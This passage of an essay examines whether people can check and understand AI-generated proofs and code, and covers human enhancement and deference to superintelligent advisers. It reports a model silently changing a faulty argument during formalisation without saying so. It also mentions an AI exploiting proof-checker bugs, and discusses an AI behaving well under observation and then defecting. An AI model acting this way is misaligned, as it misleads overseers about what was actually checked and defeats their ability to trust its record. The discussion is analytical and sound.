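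That evidence is better at exposing definitions that are too narrow than ones that are too loose. If a definition left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would reject any proof of it. If a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and easier to prove.

Someone also has to run the code and check that it takes no shortcuts. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can skip a step with the command "sorry" or add a false axiom, and describes a command that reveals both. Running the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He could finish only after Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so he depended on the company whose claim he was checking.

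People still have to trust the kernel, the small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. Lean's kernel has had a bug that could let through a false proof, and an AI under pressure to produce proofs might exploit another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how people guard against this by running several kernels written in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. One of these kernels took 28 minutes to check the Riemann proof.

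Two of the other checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, assuming standard set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement and not a similar one.

Tymoczko's point still holds, because part of the evidence for the theorem is that many computers gave the same answer. That evidence is very strong, though. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put his confidence in the Riemann proof at 98 or 99%, about as high as the Kepler referees' confidence after four years.

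### What the check leaves unexplained

A Lean proof can be correct even if the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), is never negative in that range. When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was sound.

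They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The paper bounds one quantity using four extra derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs five and uses a different calculation. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the result is true are reading an argument that no machine has checked.

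Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. Like the theorems about predicting superintelligences, this result concerns all possible cases, so it does not show whether somebody could translate this particular paper faithfully.

The difference between proving a result and explaining it matters most for the Riemann Hypothesis, because almost nobody had doubted that the hypothesis was true. "We really wanted to know why it was true," Maynard said. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who defended him, wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin.

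Calegari's argument is stronger than Conrad's, as long as Alpöge keeps his promise to write the proof out properly. People can study the code now, knowing they won't waste effort on a false proof. Conrad's complaint would be stronger if releasing the code replaced explaining it.

### Code that AI writes and people run

A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis can be checked against a one-line statement, but most software has no comparable statement of what it should do. Programmers instead test a program on examples and read one another's changes, and AI is making it harder for them to read every change.

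Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own products and systems in May 2026. Jarred Sumner used AI to port 535,496 lines of Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, in 11 days. Both were describing their own work. In July 2026, He et al. reported on 802 developers whose output had doubled.

None of these figures measures human review, but some limit how much there could have been. Someone reading 535,496 lines in 11 days, without stopping to eat or sleep, would have 1.8 seconds per line. A team could have read them more carefully. Programmers can also check a port by comparing its behaviour with the original's, which they can't do with new software. If the 802 developers spent as long on review as before, each piece of work got half as much attention. Anthropic's 80% measures only who wrote the code, so people may have read every line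 or almost none.

Formal proof can replace some of this reading. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI had converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this approach because it is easy to specify: decompressing a compressed file should return the original. Specifying a good social network or a fair system for assessing benefits would be much harder, and proving that the code matches the specification would not help if the specification was wrong.

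### Whether a group could understand these results

The table shows roughly how long one person would need just to read the code, at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year.

| Code | Lines | Working years for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Bun port | 535,496 | 0.7 |
| Yang–Mills existence | about 1 million | 1.4 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 18 |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17 million | 24 |
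| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | 60 |

Reading the classification would take one person more than a career, but sixty people could read it between them in a year. Reading code is not the same as understanding it, and nobody would choose to learn mathematics this way. But these figures probably overstate the amount of mathematics. AI produced about 500,000 lines of Lean on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and pruning cut them to about 200,000. Alpöge says his own code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

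Checking a proof can also help people understand it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he had "small lingering doubts" about. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the theorem and simplified its proof without fully understanding it, according to Lean (2026). Scholze described Lean as an assistant "in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

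The new AI proofs are best described as results that nobody has yet taken the time to understand. Mathematicians were arguing about the Riemann proof only days after it became public, and OpenAI has still not published the written Yang–Mills proof. Some of these proofs may turn out to be too much for one person to understand, as the original classification was. But nothing so far shows that a group of people could not understand them. A few weeks without understanding would be very poor evidence of that, since mathematicians needed two decades to close one gap in the classification, a proof written by people.

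The shortage of readers is more immediate. If a specialist needed a month to understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the collection would take 60 years of work, or one year for sixty specialists. In that year, OpenAI could produce many more such collections at three hours of computing per paper.

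## How far human intelligence can be enhanced

The argument that people would have to rely on others to understand the world applies only to people who don't enhance their own intelligence. Someone who doesn't want to rely on others could therefore try to become smarter, but this would work only if some method could raise intelligence far enough and soon enough.

Vinge called this possibility intelligence amplification. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that it was already happening, because every improvement in how people find and share information makes them somewhat more intelligent. Even in 1993, he wrote, someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) added that amplification might let researchers keep up as an intelligence explosion approached. It might not slow the transition,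 but many thoughtful people could watch events and perhaps influence them. That would require what he called a soft takeoff, which lasts years, because nobody could enhance themselves during a hard takeoff of under 100 hours.

In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil proposes that humans merge with machines. He expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s and connect the brain's upper layers to artificial neurons in the cloud. He predicts that this will expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so if the robots arrived in 2038, an enhanced mind would have to double in capacity roughly every four months. Nobody has shown that such a robot can work in a human brain, and the methods people can test today are much more modest.

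### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each one before the parents choose which to implant. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. Parents who want a more intelligent child can pick the embryo with the highest score. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that companies already sell this service.

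The average benefit follows from a short formula:

expected gain = E(n) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings, and E(n) is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the mean. For a normal distribution, E(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. Choosing from a thousand embryos would therefore give only about twice the gain of choosing from ten.

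The best-known optimistic estimate comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which sets s, the standard deviation among sibling embryos, at 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would then gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. The 7.5 follows from assuming that genes explain half the variance in IQ and that the score captures all of that genetic variance. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225, of which 112.5 is genetic. The genetic variance among siblings is half that of the whole population, or 56.25, and the square root of 56.25 is 7.5.

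Real scores capture much less. If a score predicts a share R² of the variation in the population, then s = 15√(R²/2). *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a score that predicted 4.3%, so s was about 2.2. In simulations of embryos based on the genomes of real adults, choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and choosing the best of five, a typical number for one IVF cycle, gained about 2.5.

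Later estimates disagree about how accurate a score could become. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit at a gain of about 9 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, if a score captured everything that common genetic variants contribute. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the limit at about 6 points, based on a study of siblings in which common variants explained 14% of the variation in IQ.

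In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). The 14 points are the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who did not select would get an average embryo, so selecting the best one gains only about 7 points. The table applies the formula to each of these scores.

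| Score | Share of IQ variation predicted | Spread among siblings (s) | Gain from 5 embryos | Gain from 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All genetic effects (Shulman and Bostrom) | 50% | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| All common variants (Gwern) | 33% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Nucleus, adjusted for test error | 19% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Limit from sibling data | 14% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, without the adjustment | about 11% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
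| Score from 2019 (Karavani and colleagues) | 4.3% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Nucleus's result seems to exceed the limit for any score based on common variants, but the company's adjustment for test error probably explains this. The company tested its genetic score against a brief verbal and numerical reasoning test. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary found in 2020 that when people took this test twice, their results correlated at only about 0.6. Random errors in a test make a genetic score look less predictive than it is, so the company scaled its result up. The same correction would raise the 14% limit to about 23%, and the gain from ten embryos to nearly 8 points.

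Correcting for test error is reasonable, because parents care about a child's ability, not luck on a short test. But the correction assumes that the score predicts general intelligence, when it may partly predict skill at this kind of test.

### Whether the scores are valid

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately predict which embryo would be smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Freedom Bunker also reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the technique experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than clinical outcomes. Direct evidence on adult intelligence will not be available for many years, because the children must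 first reach adulthood.

The watchdog and the company could both be right, because choosing embryos by score can raise the average IQ of the children born, even if the score usually fails to identify the best embryo. Karavani and colleagues showed this with height, which scores predict much better than IQ. In 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven and was shorter than the family average in five.

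The range of outcomes for IQ is wide too. Karavani's group considered average parents choosing among ten embryos using a genetic score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ. They expected the child's IQ to be about 106, with a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125. The child would still have a one-in-four chance of scoring below the population average.

Another dispute is over what the scores measure. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that people with similar genes often live in the same places and in similar social and economic conditions, so a score can mistake the effects of these conditions for genetic effects. Testing a score on siblings removes most of this problem, because siblings usually grow up in the same home. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, but all were of European ancestry, and scores predict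 less well for people who are underrepresented in the data.

A much larger gain would require repeated selection. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom expect selection on its own to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They thought the effects could be larger if eggs and sperm could be grown from stem cells. Laboratories could then take cells from the best embryos, grow eggs and sperm from them, combine these into new embryos and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. They estimated that ten such rounds might add up to 130 points, minus any loss from diminishing returns.

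That would take people well past the range where anyone has tested the scores. It assumes that variants which each add a fraction of a point would keep adding up in combinations no human has ever had. It also depends on a technique that nobody has yet used to produce a human baby.

### Implants in the brain

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain and turns them into text, speech or cursor movements. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people who had received such implants in clinical trials up to 2023. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, implanted its first device in a person in January 2024 and reported 21 participants two years later. Most people in these trials are paralysed, and the implants give them back some ability to communicate or control a device.

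Brain implants that decode attempted speech have produced impressive recent results, though they are still slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute. In 2023 Willett and colleagues enabled a woman who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease to communicate at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Metzger and colleagues reached 78 words a minute that year with a woman who had had a stroke. In 2024 Card and colleagues got 97.5% of words right for a man with motor neurone disease, at about 32 words a minute.

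Vinge thought in 1993 that a brain-computer link of even 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke patients. Today's implants help people at much lower speeds. English text carries about one bit per letter for a reader who knows the context, so an implant that produces 78 words a minute transmits about 7 bits a second. Neuralink's first patient reached 8 bits a second when moving a cursor.

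A faster connection might not make a healthy person much more capable. Zheng and Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people produce only about 10 bits a second whether they are typing, speaking or playing a video game, although their senses take in vastly more. If they are right, the limit is in the brain, so an implant would give a healthy person little more than a keyboard or telephone does. Their measure counts what people do, not everything they think, so an implant that helped with thinking could still be valuable.

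The nearest thing to such an implant is a device that stimulates the brain to improve memory. In 2018 Ezzyat and colleagues studied 25 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. When a computer detected that a person was unlikely to remember a word, it stimulated the brain, which made later recall about 15% more likely. Hampson and colleagues found a gain of about 35% with a different method in a smaller group. But epilepsy often impairs memory, so both teams may have restored part of a lost function. No trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent.

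### Drugs, training and school

Drugs work faster than the other methods in this section, but their effects are small. Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined the results of trials that gave healthy adults a single dose. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. If the larger gain carried over to an IQ test, it would raise the score by about 3 points until the drug wore off.

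Brain training does worse. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) reviewed 87 publications on exercises for working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. People improved at tasks like the ones they practised, but the reviewers found no convincing gain in intelligence when the comparison group also did some kind of training.

The evidence for schooling is much better than the evidence for embryo selection. In a 2018 meta-analysis covering more than 600,000 people, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. One or two more years of school may therefore raise IQ about as much as using the best current genetic score to choose among five embryos, and schooling can benefit people who are already alive. It isn't certain whether schooling raises general intelligence or only the particular skills the tests measure.

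### Growing up while AI improves

If parents choose an embryo in late 2026, the child will be born in 2027 and turn 20 in 2047. The length of the tasks AI can do has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would double about twice during the pregnancy.

How much the delay matters depends on when powerful AI arrives. If the Metaculus forecasters are right about October 2032, the child will be five when the first general AI system appears, and selection will have come far too late. If the median expert of the Forecasting Research Institute is right about 2050, the same child will be 23 and could be starting a research career. Adults can use implants and drugs, but a new implant needs years of clinical trials, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

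Even on the slow forecast, the effect on a whole population would be small. IVF accounts for less than 3% of American births. If each of those babies gained 7 IQ points, the average for all babies born that year would rise by about 0.2 points.

Gaining 7 IQ points would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 68th percentile. If a whole group gained 7 points and its spread stayed the same, about four times as many of its members would score above 145. That could help a good deal if progress depends on a few exceptionally talented people.

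But some people already have IQs above 145. One round of embryo selection would create more people like today's most able specialists, not people who could understand things that no specialist can. The extra specialists could still be useful interpreters, especially if only people as able as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves can learn from superhuman systems. But they would eventually fall behind if the machines' output kept doubling.

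Interpreters who exceeded the human range might create a different problem. One reader of Vinge's 1993 essay warned him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge's friend Mike Gannis argued, and Vinge agreed, that people carry aggressive instincts from millions of years of evolution, while designers could leave such instincts out of a machine. As a remedy, Vinge proposed keeping the research public and sharing its benefits as widely as possible.

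### Whether an AI assistant counts as enhancement

Biological enhancement is slow, but people could claim to have already enhanced themselves by using AI. Much of the intelligence amplification Vinge described was of this kind, and in Kurzweil's plan the part of human intelligence that grows a millionfold is outside the skull.

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known argument for counting outside aids as part of the mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up.

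They named four features that make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He always has it and regularly uses it, he can easily find the information in it, he accepts that information without question, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. They were less sure that the fourth was necessary.

A person who consults an AI assistant all day could meet the first two conditions, and may meet the third even when that is unwise. The fourth fails whenever the assistant gives an answer that is new to the user, as most of its answers are, whereas Otto's notebook records conclusions he has already reached. Without the fourth condition, a person would count as already believing whatever their assistant was going to tell them, including things they had never thought about.

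The main objection applies to the notebook as well. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. A pencil helps a mathematician work out a sum, but nobody concludes that the pencil is doing arithmetic. The objection is less effective against an AI assistant, which does work out the sum. But an assistant that does the thinking looks more like a separate thinker than part of the user's mind.

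Clark and Chalmers suggested that another person, such as a trusted collaborator, could sometimes hold part of one's beliefs. If so, someone who relied completely on an enhanced interpreter could claim the interpreter's beliefs as their own and would no longer count as depending on anyone. This avoids the argument too easily, because it renames the arrangement without making the person any better able to work with the reasons for those beliefs.

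Chess shows how the human contribution to a human-computer team can shrink. In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and a few years later organisers began holding such events. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won one against teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves on their moves.

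Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 review of 106 experiments. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, people who want the best result will have more and more reason to delegate the work to the machine.

An assistant can still enhance a person's understanding when it explains something and the person can then apply the reasoning to a new case. A fair test of this would take away the assistant, change the problem slightly, and let people keep their paper. Few mathematicians could write a long proof without paper, and it only stores the steps they have worked out. The students who did worse than their classmates after losing their GPT-4 tutor had delegated at least some of the thinking to it.

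## Relying on others to understand

People who do not enhance themselves, or cannot do it fast enough, would have to depend on someone else's understanding of the world. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when one person believes something because someone else has the evidence for it. They have mostly studied dependence on human experts, but much of what they found also applies to machines.

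### A physics paper with 99 authors

Hardwig (1985) observed in *Epistemic Dependence* that most people have no evidence of their own for most of what they believe, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He thought these beliefs could still be rational, because a person can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim. For instance, the person may know that the expert has studied the question for years. Those reasons concern the expert and do not add to the evidence for the claim, so somebody in the chain of people relying on one another must have that evidence.

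His main example was an experiment on short-lived particles at Stanford's accelerator, which 99 authors reported in one short article. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The team then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events, and one group spent about 60 person-years on a third of this analysis. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the experiment took about 280 person-years, or seven 40-year careers.

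According to Hardwig, many of the authors would not have known how the team got a given number in the article. The authors could not have made the changes to theory that their result might require, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

Hardwig thought this could mean either that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or that the team knows the result but no single member does. He left the choice to his readers. Under either description, people in 1985 depended on one another for knowledge, with no superhuman minds involved.

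The physicists depended on each other, but Hardwig's dependence on them was one-sided. He had struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he doubted he could ever acquire the evidence for relativity. Many people are already in the position that the numbered argument predicts for everyone without enhancement, but only on some subjects.

### What people hand over

Understanding may be harder to pass from one person to another than knowledge. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy can repeat the cause, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down.

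Linda Zagzebski, another philosopher, concludes that nobody can give understanding directly to someone else. A good teacher can only recreate the conditions in which a student may come to understand. Alison Hills agrees, and thinks this matters most in ethics. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), she considers several explanations for why taking moral views on trust seems odd. One is that people should try to gain moral understanding and use it in their own judgements.

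Trusting others can still be reasonable. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives people at best knowledge, not understanding, but argues that ignoring reliable testimony would not help them understand more. A person who has no chance of understanding a question loses nothing by accepting a reliable answer from someone else.

In *Testifying Understanding* (2015), Kenneth Boyd disputes the premise. He argues that taking in a sentence can be enough for understanding when the listener can fit the new fact into connections they already grasp. For example, someone who has played simple video games understands how to play Pong once they are told to move the paddle to hit the square. How easily understanding can be passed on this way depends on the listener. One chess master can tell another in a sentence what a beginner would need months to absorb.

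Boyd's argument is convincing for easy cases, but he does not extend it to hard ones. He gives the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of something easy for a mathematics professor. A professor can easily understand the statement of the hypothesis, but understanding why it should be true is far harder.

A superintelligence could therefore help people understand anything for which they already had the concepts, and could teach them more concepts one easy step at a time. Students learn mathematics this way now, and it takes years. Only the interpreter would understand whatever people had no time to learn, and people would receive only beliefs or decisions about it.

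A client whose lawyer has read a contract is in much the same position. The client learns that the contract is safe to sign, and can then either make the decision or leave it to the lawyer. Keeping the decision is worth less than it seems if the lawyer supplies every belief that bears on it. And because the client does not know why the contract is safe, they cannot tell when a change in the law makes it unsafe, so they have to keep going back to the lawyer.

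### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig thought that a rational layperson usually has to defer to experts, but he admitted that this is little help when the experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), where he listed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

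Novices usually cannot tell whether an expert's premises are true, but they can sometimes notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks answering every objection is some evidence of greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of it, because a skilled debater can produce them without knowing more. An AI system can produce smooth replies on any subject and for either side, and AI systems have already proved more persuasive than human experts. People could therefore learn little about whether a superintelligence was right from how it argued, unless an equally able opponent was trying to expose its mistakes. Even then, people in the debate trials made many errors.

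**Agreement.** Goldman's most useful result for AI is about counting heads. Suppose an adviser says that a claim is true. A novice should multiply the odds on the claim by

P(the adviser says so, if it is true) ÷ P(the adviser says so, if it is false).

If an adviser is right 90% of the time, both when a claim is true and when it is false, their endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.1, or 9. When a second adviser agrees, the second factor depends on how likely that agreement was, given what the first adviser said. If the second adviser works independently, the factor is 9 again, and ten independent advisers who all agree turn even odds into about 3.5 billion to one.

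Goldman compares this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is certain to agree whether the claim is true or false, so the factor is 1/1 and the odds stay at nine to one however many followers there are. A follower who agrees only 80% of the time also adds no evidence if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right.

Copies of one AI model are rather like such followers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies can give different answers, and asking several removes some random errors but not the mistakes they all share. Suppose every copy gives the same false answer to 8% of questions, and each copy makes random errors on 2% of the rest. One copy would then be right about 90% of the time. A vote among ten thousand copies would be right 92% of the time, and could be unanimous when it was wrong.

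Comparing answers from different models helps less than one might hope, because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when the second system reached the answer in a different way, or looked hard for flaws in the first system's reasoning and found none.

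Goldman treats credentials, such as degrees and professional licences, as a special case of agreement among experts, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. This requires examiners who can recognise good work. METR has already run short of tasks long enough to measure the best models, and no human board could set an examination that covered the full range of a superintelligence's abilities. Other AI systems could examine it, but people would then need a reason to trust those systems.

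**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Novices can use this kind of evidence because they can find out who paid without knowing any medicine. They can also find out who owns an AI system and what the owner sells.

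Unenhanced humans cannot easily find out what an AI system is aiming at, and even its makers may be wrong about that. The problem is worse if every available system has the same bias, because comparing them would not reveal it. Hardwig thought doubts about an expert's honesty should matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments themselves, and everyone would be a layperson compared with a superintelligence.

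Goldman expects track records to be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Judging a record requires knowing the right answers, but Goldman points out that a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2000, only someone with expert help could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to see the answer. If someone repeatedly makes predictions that everybody can later confirm, a novice can infer that they have some special knowledge without learning what it is.

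People can also judge a superintelligence by its track record. This may be quicker than judging a human expert, because a machine can answer thousands of questions about tomorrow's weather or next week's prices. But a clean record can't rule out rare failures. After n successes and no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so three hundred successes suggest a failure rate below 1%. Showing that a system makes a disastrous mistake less than once in a million decisions would take about three million decisions like the ones that matter, all without such a mistake, and developers may replace the system before it has made that many.

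The record is also weak evidence if the system behaves differently once the stakes are high. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that an AI with goals of its own might behave well while it was weak and under observation, then stop when it no longer needed to. The legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reasoning with that of sceptical theists, who say that apparently pointless suffering doesn't show that God has no reason for it, since God's reasons may be beyond human understanding. In both cases, what people observe no longer counts as evidence. Danaher thinks this could be either a reason to reject Bostrom's argument or a further reason to be afraid.

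Taken to the extreme, Bostrom's warning would mean that we could never trust a superior mind based on its behavior. A more moderate reading seems right to me, for ordinary systems as well. A system's record is good evidence about cases like those in the record, but weaker evidence about cases where the system has more to gain by misleading people.

Goldman called the novice's situation "often daunting". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than he is, even about human experts, and doubts that novices who try to choose between them will reliably reach better justified judgements.

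### How a weak checker can test a strong claimant

People can sometimes check an expert's answer instead of judging whether to trust the expert. Many solutions are much easier to check than to find. For example, finding the factors of 1,022,117 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 169 divisions. If a machine gives the factors as 1,009 and 1,013, a person can confirm them with one multiplication, whether or not they trust the machine.

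Some claims have no short solution that a person could check in this way. In the 1980s computer scientists showed that a checker can test many of them by asking unpredictable questions, a method they called interactive proof. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a man says that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ, he can always answer correctly. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

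She ends up with excellent evidence that the balls differ, but still doesn't know what the difference looks like. An interactive proof can give a checker knowledge from a claimant she does not trust, but not understanding.

The same idea can replace an enormous calculation. Suppose a claimant says that the values of 3x + 2xy + y add up to 10 when x and y each take the values 0 and 1. The checker asks for the total over y as a formula in x. The correct answer is 8x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1, matching the claimed 10. She then picks a random number for x, say 5, where the formula gives 41. The claimant now has to defend only the smaller claim that the expression adds up to 41 over the two values of y when x is 5, which is true because it equals 15 at y = 0 and 26 at y = 1.

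A claimant who had said 12 would have to send a false formula, such as 10x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so at a random x the false formula almost certainly gives a false total, here 51 instead of 41. The claimant then has to defend that false total in the next round, and the rounds continue until only one value is left, which the checker can work out herself. This saves no work with two variables, but with 30 the checker needs only 30 rounds instead of adding up more than a billion values.

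Adi Shamir used this method in 1990 to prove that a checker with limited time can test any claim that a computer could settle with limited memory, however long the computer would need. Such claims include who can force a win in many complicated games. But the claimant may need more computing power than any physical mind could have, and someone must first state the claim precisely enough to turn it into a formula.

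Many of the questions people would most want to ask a superintelligence have answers that are hard to check. No calculation can show whether a new constitution will still protect people in fifty years, or how much freedom a society should give up for longer lives. Researchers can test whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but the trial may miss a harm that nobody thought to look for. It is also hard to tell whether an adviser has left out something important.

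### Machines, enhanced people or institutions

Unenhanced people could look to three kinds of interpreter, and each has a different weakness.

| Interpreter | Likely grasp of the new world | Main reason for doubt | What people could do about a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | The best | Its goals, and its owner's interests | Switch to a rival system, if they still can |
| Enhanced person | Better than other people's, but perhaps not by much | An elite may look after itself | Use courts, elections and public criticism |
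| Human institution | Poor without AI advice | It may come to repeat whatever its AI says | Replace its staff, change its rules or set up a rival |

Enhanced people have motives that others can recognise, which makes their interests easier to judge. But no current method would produce people much more able than today's best specialists, so enhanced people might soon have to rely on others to understand the world too.

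Institutions know less than a superintelligence would, but they can insist on tests. A drug regulator does not have to invent a medicine, or even fully understand how it works, to demand a trial before anyone sells it. Similarly, an institution could question AI systems from rival developers, without letting the systems communicate, and give most weight to the answers it could check. This seems to be the best available arrangement. It would work only while the institution kept enough skilled people to set the tests and had enough time to wait for the results.

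### Bostrom's principle of deference

According to EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, Bostrom proposed the simpler rule that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than people's. He applied the rule to values as well as facts. A superintelligence's makers could have it work out what people would want if they had thought about it longer and better, instead of giving it a list of values.

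When a person disagrees with a much more accurate AI, the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The AI alone is right on 0.99 × 0.30, or 29.7%, of questions, and the person alone on 0.01 × 0.70, or 0.7%. The AI is therefore right in about 98% of disagreements, and a person who sometimes sides with their own opinion will usually do worse than one who always defers to the AI.

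However, the principle is about what a superintelligence believes, and people would hear only what it said. The two could differ if the system had a goal that its listeners would reject. The 99% figure also needs evidence, and a record of accuracy on easily checked questions may not carry over to questions about values, where people do not agree on what counts as right.

Philosophers have recently argued over how far such deference should go. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange argues that this is too risky with AI, because its workings are opaque and users who stop thinking lose their expertise. He would treat an AI's answer as one reason among others. Given the figures above, someone who weighed the reasons correctly would still side with the AI nearly every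 time. But people would keep forming their own opinions under Lange's approach, and so might notice if the system began to fail.

### Autonomy and political control

Kant told people to think for themselves, and someone who defers on every subject does not. Hardwig replied that nobody can follow Kant's advice on everything because there is too much to learn, and anyone who tried would end up with crude and untested beliefs. People can still choose a few subjects to think through for themselves. Hardwig's reply is strong for particle physics but weaker for ethics, where many people think that working out how to live is part of living well.

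Deference also makes manipulation easier. People can usually protect themselves by rejecting a conclusion when the reasons for it look bad, but someone who has agreed to accept conclusions they cannot follow has given up that defence. Having several advisers with opposed interests would restore some protection, unless the advisers found they could gain more by cooperating.

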